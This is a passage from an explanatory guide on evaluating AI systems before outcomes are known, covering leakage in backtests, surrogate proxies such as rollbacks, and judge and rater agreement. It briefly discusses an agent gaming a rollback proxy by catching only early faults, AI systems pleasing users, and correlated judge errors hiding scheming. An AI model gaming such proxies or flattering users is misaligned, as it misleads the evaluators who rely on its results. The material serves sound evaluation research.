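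These models let researchers measure how much later knowledge improves backtest results. Yan and colleagues used them to rate about 61,000 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When each model rated only headlines from the year after its cutoff, a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated the headlines from all years, the difference was 0.330 percentage points, about a sixth larger. A more detailed analysis also found a statistically significant benefit from the later training data.

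The main drawback of date-limited models is their small size. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters, and Qian and colleagues found that small date-limited models scored near chance even on facts from before their cutoffs. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 4 billion parameters that approach ordinary models such as Gemma-3-4B on common sense and reading comprehension, but they are still much weaker than the models companies use as agents.

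A date-limited model therefore can't replace the payments company's agent in a backtest, but it is more useful for comparison. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) recommends running a date-limited model and an ordinary one of similar size on the same task to see how much the ordinary model's later knowledge might matter. Some of the difference in their results may come from other features of their training.

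Old documents also need checking for text added later. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google", a phrase from the scans.

### Cases that a model recognises

An evaluator can hide the names in a case so that neither the system nor a judge can look up the outcome in memory. To see whether hiding them matters, she can compare how well a judge ranks the named and the disguised cases, often with a measure called *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. She takes every possible pair of one success and one failure, and counts how often the judge gave the success a higher score:

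$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{tied pairs}}{\text{successes} \times \text{failures}}$$

Random guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only ranking, not calibration.

Manchuliantsau measured this leakage in his pilot on start-ups from 2012 to 2014, of which 6 counted as successes and 15 as failures. Pairing each success with each failure gives 90 pairs. A language-model judge given no names, web addresses or investors had an AUC of 0.678, equivalent to ranking the success above the failure in about 61 pairs. When the judge was given the identities, its AUC rose to 0.761, or about 68 pairs.

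That could mean the judge remembered which companies succeeded, but the evidence is very weak. The 95% intervals, 0.419 to 0.897 and 0.515 to 0.944, mostly overlap, and Manchuliantsau doesn't claim that leakage caused the difference. A start-up's investors might also have been useful evidence in 2012, in which case showing them to the judge wouldn't be leakage. The disguised cases may have leaked as well, if the judge recognised a company from its unusual product.

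Larger tests show that models can often identify a company from news with the names removed. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models reading such news picked the right company from four candidates in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with a baseline of 28%. A model that recognises the company may then remember how its shares performed after the news.

Market data seem easier to disguise. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a trading test that replaces share symbols and dates with aliases. Attempts to recover the symbol and date together succeeded at most 1.5% of the time, although that is much harder than choosing from four companies.

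Stronger masking removes useful information along with the identifying clues. The method in *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) replaces names, products, industries, dates and all numbers, then tests whether a model can still identify the company. If it can, the method paraphrases the text and tests it again. A software reviewer couldn't work with text masked this way, because the danger of a change may lie in a single number, such as a time limit raised from 5 seconds to 50.

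### A leakage test

An evaluator can look for leakage by running the same system under different conditions. In an illustrative example, the payments company's model was released nine months ago and has a stated training cutoff six months before that. Of the 160 outages in the company's 18-month backtest, about 80 came from changes made before the cutoff and 27 from changes made after the release. The company leaves out the months in between because nobody can be sure whether the model's training data covers them.

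It first compares scores on the two periods, without search. Since the newer cases may be harder, it also needs a baseline from a person or a simple rule that couldn't have known the outcomes. With Brier scores, the comparison is

$$L = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

where $S$ is the system's score and $B$ is the baseline's. In the study by Li and colleagues, the models averaged 0.11 before and 0.24 after, and people 0.232 and 0.243, so $L$ is 0.13 − 0.011, or about 0.12. (The paper labels the 0.11 as a score with the instruction to ignore later knowledge, but its other figures suggest that it comes from runs without it.)

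A clearly positive $L$ suggests that the model remembers outcomes. It could also mean that the newer cases are harder in a way that affects the system but not the baseline, for example because programmers switched to a language the model handles badly. Even when $L$ is near zero, the model may remember the outcomes of some old cases, since a few remembered outcomes may barely change the average.

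The company then runs the agent with no search, with a frozen archive, and with live search behind a date filter. If the agent does better with live search than with the archive, someone should read the pages that changed its answers. Those pages may contain later information, or they may be genuinely old pages that the archive lacks. The comparison can't show what the model remembers from training, because all three runs use the same weights.

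Finally, the company masks the names of programmers, libraries and services. It should do this for both periods. Names can't remind the model of outcomes from after its release, so any drop in performance on the newer cases shows how much useful information the masking removed. The table shows how many outage-causing changes the agent catches when it may flag the same share of changes each time.

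| | Names visible | Names masked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stated cutoff (80 outages) | 64 (80%) | 48 (60%) | 20 points |
| After the release (27 outages) | 18 (67%) | 17 (63%) | 4 points |

The extra 16-point loss on older changes suggests that the agent recognised some of them. But if the agent had caught just three fewer masked changes in the second row, the loss there would have been 15 points and most of this evidence would have disappeared. Even if both rows had shown the same loss, the agent might have recognised old changes from the code itself.

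The company can test for that by asking the model to pick the masked project from four candidates. It can also test memory directly by giving the model the name of the service and the date of the change, but not the code, and asking about the outcome. This adapts a method from *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), which uses only a company's name and a date. The company should ask the model to choose between "outage" and "no outage" rather than ask whether it remembers, since GPT-5 was right about most of the facts it claimed not to know.

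These comparisons can't detect a badly chosen set of questions, so the company has to check separately that each case could have ended either way by the day of the test. If a clear gap remains between the two periods, the company should report their results separately and base its estimate of the agent's skill on the 27 outages and the harmless changes from after the release, even though that estimate will be much less precise.

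## Interim proxies measured before the outcome

With the cases that might have leaked removed, the payments company's backtest has only 27 outages left, and new ones can take 180 days to arrive. The company could instead measure something that happens soon after a change goes live. An *interim proxy* is a measurement that an evaluator takes before resolution and uses in place of the outcome. Researchers who test cancer drugs use tumour size this way, because they can measure it long before they know how many patients survive.

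The payments company could count rollbacks as a proxy for outages. Engineers *roll back* a change when they undo it after it has gone live, usually because something has started to go wrong. A judge's score can also serve as a proxy, but it records someone's opinion of the agent's review rather than an event in the software. If one agent's changes lead to fewer rollbacks than another's, the company still needs a reason to believe they will also lead to fewer outages.

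### Prentice's condition

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice stated a condition under which a proxy can replace an outcome in a comparison. For anyone who already knows the proxy's value, learning which system handled the case must not help to predict the outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), who build on his condition in *The Surrogate Index*, write it as a conditional independence:

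$$Y \perp W \mid S$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $W$ is the system and $S$ is the proxy. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, and two systems A and B, this means that

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, W=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, W=B)$$

for every value $s$ of the proxy. The condition may also take account of facts known beforehand, such as the size of a change.

For rollbacks, the condition is that the share of changes that cause an outage must be the same for both agents, both among changes that engineers roll back within 7 days and among changes they leave in place. The proxy doesn't have to predict every outage. Some changes left in place can still cause one, as long as this happens at the same rate for both agents.

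The condition concerns a particular pair of systems, so a proxy that is valid for comparing A with B may be invalid for comparing A with C. A company that writes "we have validated rollbacks" in its documentation should therefore also list the agents that the validation covers.

### The surrogate index, step by step

Often the evaluator has a new comparison with no outcomes yet, and old records with outcomes but no information about which system handled each case. The *surrogate index* of Athey and colleagues combines the two:

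1. Collect old cases that have both the proxies and the final outcome.
2. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the proxies and from facts known beforehand.
3. Assign new cases to the two systems at random and measure the same proxies.
4. Use the model from step 2 to predict the outcome of each new case.
5. Average the predictions for each system and subtract one average from the other.

The index itself is the prediction from step 2, the expected outcome given the proxies $S$ and the facts known beforehand $X$:

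$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s, X=x, \text{old cases}]$$

The estimated difference between the systems is then

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B}\mu(S_i,X_i) - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A}\mu(S_i,X_i)$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of new cases that each system handled.

This equals the true difference, apart from random error, under three assumptions. The assignment in step 3 must be random, or at least unrelated to anything else that affects the result. Prentice's condition must hold. The old and new cases must be *comparable*, meaning the same proxy values lead to the same outcomes in both. The evaluator can guarantee the first assumption by randomising, but can't test the other two from the data, because neither dataset contains both the system and the outcome.

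Using several proxies usually makes Prentice's condition more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online shop that judges advertisements by clicks because clicks have predicted purchases in the past. A misleading advertisement would attract many clicks and sell nothing. If the shop also measured how long visitors stayed on its website, its prediction would probably be more accurate.

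### Rollbacks that rank two agents in the wrong order

The payments company's records show that 50% of the changes that engineers rolled back within 7 days caused an outage, often the one that prompted the rollback. Only 3% of the other changes did. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) The company now tests two agents. Engineers roll back 10% of the changes that system A approved and 4% of those that system B approved. The predicted outage rates are

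$$\text{A: } 0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.03 = 0.077$$

$$\text{B: } 0.04 \times 0.50 + 0.96 \times 0.03 \approx 0.049$$

After a week, B looks clearly better, at 4.9% against 7.7%. But suppose B usually catches mistakes that cause trouble at once and often misses those that surface late, such as a certificate that expires in the fourth month, so that 8% of its changes that nobody rolled back cause an outage within 180 days. The table shows the results for 1,000 approved changes per agent.

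| | A | B, as predicted | B, after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes rolled back within 7 days | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Outages from those changes | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Changes left in place | 900 | 960 | 960 |
| Outages from those changes | 27 | 29 | 77 |
| Outage rate | 7.7% | 4.9% | 9.7% |

B is actually the worse agent. The prediction was 4.8 percentage points too low because 96% of B's changes had an outage rate 5 points higher than the estimate from the records. A smaller gap would also have reversed the order, since B is worse than A if more than about 5.9% of its unreversed changes fail.

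Testing more changes for a week would only make the company more certain of the wrong answer. Athey and colleagues provide a bound on the error. If the old and new cases are comparable, and cases with the same proxy value differ in outage rate by at most $c$ between the two systems, then the estimated difference is off by at most $c$. B's predicted lead is 2.8 points, so before relying on it, the company would need some reason to rule out a difference of about that size between the systems at the same proxy value.

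### Why a correlation is not enough

In the example, under agent A, a change that engineers rolled back was about 17 times as likely to cause an outage as one they kept, and under agent B it was about 6 times as likely. An evaluator who checked only whether rollbacks correlate with outages would have approved rollbacks as a proxy.

Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, describe three ways the method's assumptions can fail. An unobserved factor may influence both which system handles a case and how the case turns out. An unobserved factor may influence both the proxy and the outcome. Or the system may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy, as B's late errors do. Randomising the new cases doesn't prevent the second and third failures, and no statistical adjustment can recover a bypassing effect if nobody has observed the system and the outcome together.

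An unobserved common cause is especially likely when the proxy is people's behaviour. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, give the example of a streaming service. Subscribers with plenty of free time watch more this week and are also less likely to cancel next year. A feature that gets people to watch more doesn't give them more free time, so it will keep fewer of them than you would expect from the correlation. Total viewing can even rise while the number of subscribers falls, if the feature greatly increases viewing among people who would have stayed anyway and slightly reduces it among people who are close to cancelling. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

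The classic medical example of a failed proxy is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), whose main results appeared in 1991. Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors were prescribing drugs that suppress those beats. The investigators first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Over an average of about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Although the drugs suppressed the extra beats, they apparently also caused fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the count of extra beats didn't capture.

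Past randomised experiments can deal with the common-cause problem. For each one, the evaluator estimates how much the change moved the proxy and how much it moved the outcome. Because chance decided who received each change, free time and similar factors don't systematically distort these estimates. Bibaut and colleagues use many such experiments to learn how the proxy affects the outcome.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in testing whether a proxy tracks the outcome by measuring the effects on both in the same users. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its proxy and its outcome will look better, so the two will seem to move together even in experiments where the change did nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment in half at random, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect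 on the outcome in the other.

### A job-training programme predicted from its first 18 months

Athey and colleagues tested their index on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, the original researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and had employment records for the next nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

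Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. They used data from 13,725 people in three other Californian locations to estimate how early results relate to later ones. The table compares their prediction with the simplest alternative, which assumes the early effect continues unchanged.

| Quarters of early data | Early effect carried forward | Surrogate index |
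|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The early effect was large and then faded, so assuming that the effect seen over six quarters would continue nearly doubled the estimated benefit. The index corrected for this by using data from elsewhere on what early employment had led to. With only one quarter of data, however, the index was less accurate than simply extending the early effect.

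Since the researchers had the real outcomes, they could also test the assumptions. After one quarter, knowing whether someone had been in the programme still changed the predicted employment rate by 5.2 points, which clearly violated Prentice's condition. After six quarters, it changed the rate by 0.4 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparability failed its test at six quarters, but the difference was only 1.1 points and the estimate was still good.

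Most of the method's apparent precision comes from its assumptions. Without assuming Prentice's condition, six quarters of data would show only that the effect lay between −18.6 and +12.4 points. The researchers could also see which length of early data worked, which someone evaluating a new programme couldn't do. They suggest building a library of proxies that have matched long-term results in several studies, and this study contributes one entry.

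### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger record of 200 experiments, with 1,098 variants in total, on Netflix's personalisation algorithms. It used the first 14 days of a measure to predict each variant's average effect on that measure over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the result.

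They report that the two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the variants had no statistically significant effect at 63 days, so always predicting "no effect" would have agreed with the 63-day result 79% of the time. The 95% figure also seems slightly too high. The index found no significant effect for about 86.5% of variants, and since the 63-day result did so for only 79%, the two could have agreed on at most about 92.5%.

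More usefully, Zhang and colleagues found that 79% of the variants selected for launch by the index had a significant positive effect at 63 days. The index identified 65% of the variants that deserved a launch, and none of its selections turned out to be significantly harmful. The researchers calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week experiments to make up for the good variants the index missed. They conclude that the trade is probably worthwhile, because shorter tests could allow up to four times as many experiments.

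A safety evaluator should be careful about borrowing this conclusion. The payments company loses far more by overlooking a dangerous agent than Netflix loses by overlooking an improvement. The Netflix outcome was also easy to predict, since the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. Most of the outages the payments company is waiting for haven't begun by day 14.

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, found a similar result at The Boston Globe. They used a discount experiment on about 45,000 digital subscribers to learn who should get a lower price. A rule based on long-term revenue predicted from six months of payments and reading habits did about as well as a rule based on actual long-term revenue, and better than a rule that aimed for short-term results. Yang and colleagues state that they can rule out large losses from using the prediction,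 but Sigerson and colleagues point out that the test comparing the first two rules had little power to detect a difference.

### What online platforms have learned

Sigerson and colleagues collected the experience of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities at a one-day workshop. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. In one of the published cases they cite, Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

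The size of an effect changes more often. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after launch, but by only 2.5% in the long run. In an experiment on the music service Pandora, the effect of extra advertising after a year could be more than double the effect at two months.

The exceptions mostly involve pricing, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and the quality of content. Facebook switched off several filters for poor content, including clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's. In both cases, material that people clicked on but later tired of scored well early on. This is a worrying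 precedent for AI systems, which can also look good at first by pleasing their users.

Participants found that the early value of the outcome itself was often hard to beat as a proxy. They preferred simple proxies to elaborate models, partly because people stop trusting a number that nobody can explain. But the early value works badly when the outcome is a rare, one-time event such as booking a trip. An outage is that kind of event, so the payments company probably needs to track something like rollbacks as well as early outages.

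Workshop participants also agreed that a proxy generally works only for experiments of the same kind. One described a company that finds activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 the way it used to.

These are the views of practitioners, and some rest on results that their companies haven't published. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evidence is scarce. Companies also stop experiments that look bad early, so they know much less about whether bad early results would have lasted. The participants nevertheless agreed that validating a proxy requires running at least some experiments to the end.

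### Written tests and laboratory work

AI safety evaluators rely heavily on proxies when they assess whether a model could help someone do something dangerous. The most direct evidence comes from an *uplift study*, in which two groups attempt the same task and only one has access to the model. Such studies are slow and expensive, so evaluators usually give the model a written test instead.

Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe AISI's version in *Long-Form Tasks*. The model writes detailed instructions for a laboratory project, such as making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without spreading the new gene through pollen. A second language model grades the instructions from 0 to 10 using a rubric written by experts. Instructions that score 5 or more count as "feasible". The grader scores each set of instructions ten times, and AISI reports the median.

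For this proxy to work, the grader has to apply the rubric correctly, and a plan that satisfies the rubric has to help a person in the laboratory. AISI tested only the first of these. The grader marked 86% of the petunia plans by OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. When experts checked a small sample of feasible plans from the models AISI tested, they lowered the scores of more than 70%. The experts kept closely to the rubric, so they weren't applying a different standard. The grader was simply more lenient, especially about plans that failed to name a required component. (A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a plan fell below 5.)

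AISI expects the method to be a helpful proxy for studies in which people hand in written work, but says it is unclear whether the scores predict success in a laboratory, where people must work out why an experiment failed and try again.

The biology trial of Hong and colleagues shows how large the gap between a proxy and the outcome can be. The models had done well on written biology tests, but only 5.2% of the novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The team had assumed rates of 40.4% and 18.8% when planning the trial, and experts and superforecasters had predicted 27.0% and 12.0%.

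Everyone had greatly overestimated how many novices would finish, but they may not have been wrong about how much the models would help. The forecasters expected access to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's wide 95% interval. The trial therefore doesn't refute the written tests, but it shows that a high score on them isn't enough to predict that novices will succeed. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. Neither their trial nor AISI's work compares long-form scores with laboratory results on the same tasks, so the second link remains untested.

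### Early progress inside the same trial

Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got, which gives more proxies to compare with completion. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. An evaluator who had measured only these early steps would have reported that the models helped.

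A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people completed all the core tasks, which is too few to tell whether early progress leads to more completions. Progress through the steps is useful evidence that a model removes early obstacles, but it is still unproven as a proxy for finishing the whole sequence.

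Some of the other measurements look like worse proxies. People with models asked for their first laboratory materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An evaluator who used speed as the proxy would have seen an advantage that disappeared at the next step. The amount of text people exchanged with the models didn't predict success at growing cells either. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

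### Feeling faster and following advice

People's impressions also proved unreliable in a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%. But tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

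A survey would have got the direction of the effect wrong. METR's result applied to the tools of early 2025, but in a February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI tools cut working time by 18% for programmers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. The intervals for both estimates included zero. METR considered the estimates unreliable because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those may be the tasks where the tools save the most time, so the true benefit was probably larger.

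The update shows that a validation can quickly go out of date, though not that the programmers' impressions have become accurate. Anyone who used the first trial to correct later surveys, on the assumption that programmers overestimate AI's help by about 40 percentage points, would have been applying an adjustment based on tools that few people still used.

AISI tested a different proxy, whether people follow a model's advice. In its trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies and interests. About 75% of those who received advice later reported following it. After two to three weeks, they had no lasting gain in well-being over the control group.

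The 75% measures influence, which is valuable only if the advice is good. A developer could easily have presented it as a success, since people seldom act on advice they consider useless, while an evaluator worried about manipulation might count it as a risk. The well-being score is also an interim proxy, because advice to change careers could take years to benefit the people who follow it.

Across these studies, proxies have held up best when they were early values of the same quantity, in experiments similar to those that established the link. Early employment and early viewing, for example, each predicted their later levels. Perceived speed and the count of extra heartbeats failed outright as proxies, and following advice didn't lead to greater well-being. Researchers don't yet have enough outcomes to judge written plans or early laboratory steps.

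### Revalidating a proxy for a new model

A new model can make different mistakes from the old one, so the payments company has to check its proxy again whenever it changes the agent. It should first ask how one of the agent's changes could cause an outage without being rolled back in the first week. Faults that build up slowly or depend on a date could do this. The company can then add proxies that would reveal some of these faults, such as rising memory use or the number of small errors in the first 30 days.

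Next, the company should work out how badly the proxy would have to fail to change the decision. In the example, B stops being the better agent when more than about 5.9% of its unreversed changes cause outages, compared with 3% in the records. Once the outcomes arrive, the company can test for a gap of that size by comparing the outage rates of A and B among changes that engineers left in place, which directly checks Prentice's condition. By the usual approximation for comparing two rates, an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 3% and 5.9% requires about 770 such changes per agent. Engineers roll back only 4% of B's changes, so for B that means about 800 approvals.

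At 20 approvals per working day, the company would collect them in about eight weeks and then wait another 180 days for the last outcome. It can get a partial answer much earlier by testing whether the 7-day proxy predicts outages up to day 60 equally well for both agents. If B's unreversed changes are already failing more often than A's, the company should stop using the proxy immediately. If they aren't, that is only weak evidence for the proxy, because B's worst errors may not appear until the fourth month.

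The company can also check the rollback proxy against older agents whose outcomes are complete. For each pair of these agents, it can see whether the one the proxy would have favoured had the lower final outage rate. Four older agents give six pairs, but these aren't independent tests, since one unusual agent affects three of them. The check is also less informative if the new model belongs to a different family or reviews a different kind of software.

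The company should also keep the proxy out of the agent's instructions and training while using it for evaluation. An agent rewarded for few rollbacks could learn to catch only the faults that show up in the first week, the same weakness that made B look good. Engineers can also make the proxy unreliable if their manager sets a target for fewer rollbacks and they start leaving doubtful changes in place.

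Until the new agent has passed the check, the company can report that engineers rolled back 4% of the agent's changes, and that the predicted outage rate, which depends on old records, is 4.9%. As cases resolve, the company can use them to test and correct the prediction.

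## Judgement and agreement in place of an outcome

The payments company can eventually check its rollback proxy against real outages, but not for the 200 changes its agent rejected, because those have no outcomes. An evaluator can instead ask experts or models for their opinions and see whether they agree, check whether the agent's own forecasts are consistent with one another, or pay judges for predicting one another's answers. She can do all of this on the day the agent finishes. But none of these methods measures the event, so she needs some other reason to think the resulting grade is accurate.

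### How researchers' opinions became an answer key

TASTE tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers, and Baig and colleagues had to build its answer key from opinions. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have led to those proposals, and the team added more questions. The model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of the questions.

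Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the three proposals for each question on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, and 83% when that researcher's two scores also differed by at least 2 points, although only 18 comparisons met both conditions.

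Baig and colleagues looked for cases where people agree, because the right answer is unclear where they don't. They kept a pair of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident and had scored them at least 2 points apart, rather than selecting directly for agreement. Each proposal could appear in at most ten pairs. In the 92 remaining pairs, the other researchers' scores mostly supported the confident researcher's label in 63, mostly opposed it in 16, and were tied or evenly split in the rest. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the answer key depends heavily on that person's taste.

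The estimate of 77% human agreement also depends on which pairs the team includes. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, and about 70% on the 52 pairs that don't involve the four most frequently repeated proposals.

The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, give or take roughly 10 points. Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was the only one to beat chance by the team's test, though narrowly. With 19 models, one could easily do that well by luck. However, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that its result wasn't just luck.

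Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were told to focus on the quality of the idea. Fable 5 matched the label in 69% of pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but in only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When the team hid the question, agreement on those 18 pairs rose to 47%.

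Filtering for likely agreement makes the answer key more dependable, but it leaves out many of the proposals researchers would most like a second opinion on. A model that scored 100% on TASTE might still be no help with those proposals.

Evaluators may be able to settle some of the disagreements. In the recorded discussions, 17% arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Those expectations are forecasts, so running a few of the experiments would probably teach an evaluator more than recruiting ten more researchers.

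### Clearer rubrics and the agreement of model judges

If several model judges disagree about an output, the rubric may be ambiguous. One possible fix is to rewrite the unclear clauses until the judges agree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether this also brings the judges closer to human judgements.

They used five judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on three benchmarks with existing human ratings. SummEval contains news summaries rated by experts, HealthBench contains medical conversations marked by physicians, and USR contains chatbot dialogues. For each rubric, they found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them. That model had no access to the human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

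Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They used a different measure on each benchmark for the judges' agreement with people, so values in the last column can be compared only within a row. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Benchmark | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
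|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

After correction for nine tests, only the rise in agreement among judges on SummEval was statistically significant. That rise came from choosing the contested clauses to rewrite, since rewriting the others had almost no effect on agreement. The SummEval judges agreed more with each other, but their match with the experts did not detectably change. The rewriting may still have affected that match, but the interval allows only a small improvement.

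Han and Kim suggest a plausible explanation, which is that a model rewriting an ambiguous clause has to choose one of its meanings and, without human labels, has no way to check that the experts meant the same one. They recommend using disagreement among judges to find the unclear clauses, then using the original instructions or a few human labels to decide what those clauses should mean. Under this approach, the payments company would ask its engineers what "risky" means before asking a model to define it.

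### Errors that every judge shares

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* why agreement could be dangerously misleading in AI safety research. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory experiment reveals about a future AI system.

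Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers use human approval to train AI systems as researchers, the remaining mistakes will be those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Copies of a model share weights and training data, so they will also tend to make the same mistakes, which can then survive several rounds of review and end up in an overall safety assessment. Physicists eventually gave up the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, because experiments contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because the test of an overoptimistic assessment might be the release of a dangerous system.

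Even correct findings can mislead if an evaluator treats them as independent when they aren't. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing its own goal). Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and so amount to one piece of evidence, the chance is still about 33%.

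This is an argument rather than a measurement, and the available evidence supports only parts of it. In Han and Kim's preliminary checks, for example, two judges from different companies made the same mistake. The rubric prohibited follow-up questions, and the reply consisted entirely of them. Both judges passed it, although one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, first wrote correctly that the reply broke the rule. On SummEval, three Claude models also agreed with one another more than three small models from different companies did, although model size could explain this.

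These examples show that judges can share errors, but not that the errors will stay hidden. Han and Kim caught the mistake because they had written the reply to be obviously bad. Greenblatt observed that AI reviewers' ratings tracked real progress poorly, again in cases where he could find out what had happened. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many current errors fairly easily. None of this evidence measures whether models share more errors than human experts do on the same research tasks.

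An evaluator can measure shared errors wherever outcomes are known. Suppose the payments company shows two model judges 100 old changes that caused outages, and each judge misses 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have about 4 misses in common. If they have 15 in common, the second judge catches only 5 of the 20 changes the first one missed, and adds much less protection than the company might expect.

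Some faults are hard for anyone to see, so the company should also pair a model with an engineer who misses 20 faults. If the two share only 6 mistakes, a mixed panel would be much safer. Bowkis and colleagues also predict that models will make different mistakes from people. If they are right, that would be a reason to use mixed panels, even though human reviewers may struggle to spot such mistakes in a model's own research.

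Similar tests have been proposed for research, using completed projects whose results came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, or tasks that an expert can grade but a novice can't. These tests would show whether judges make the same errors on questions with known answers. An evaluator would still have to argue that the same pattern holds for questions whose answers never become known.

### Checking a system's forecasts against each other

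An evaluator can also look for mistakes without a judge, because some sets of forecasts can't all be right. Suppose the manufacturer's strategy system estimates the probability that its main competitor will cut prices before July (A) and the probability that a second competitor will (B). The evaluator also asks how likely it is that both will cut prices and that at least one will.

| What happens | True statements among "A" and "B" | True statements among "A and B" and "A or B" |
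|---|---|---|
| Neither cuts prices | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one does | 1 | 1 |
| Both do | 2 | 2 |

The two counts are equal whatever happens, so their expected values must be equal too. The expected number of true statements is the sum of their probabilities, which gives

$$P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B)$$

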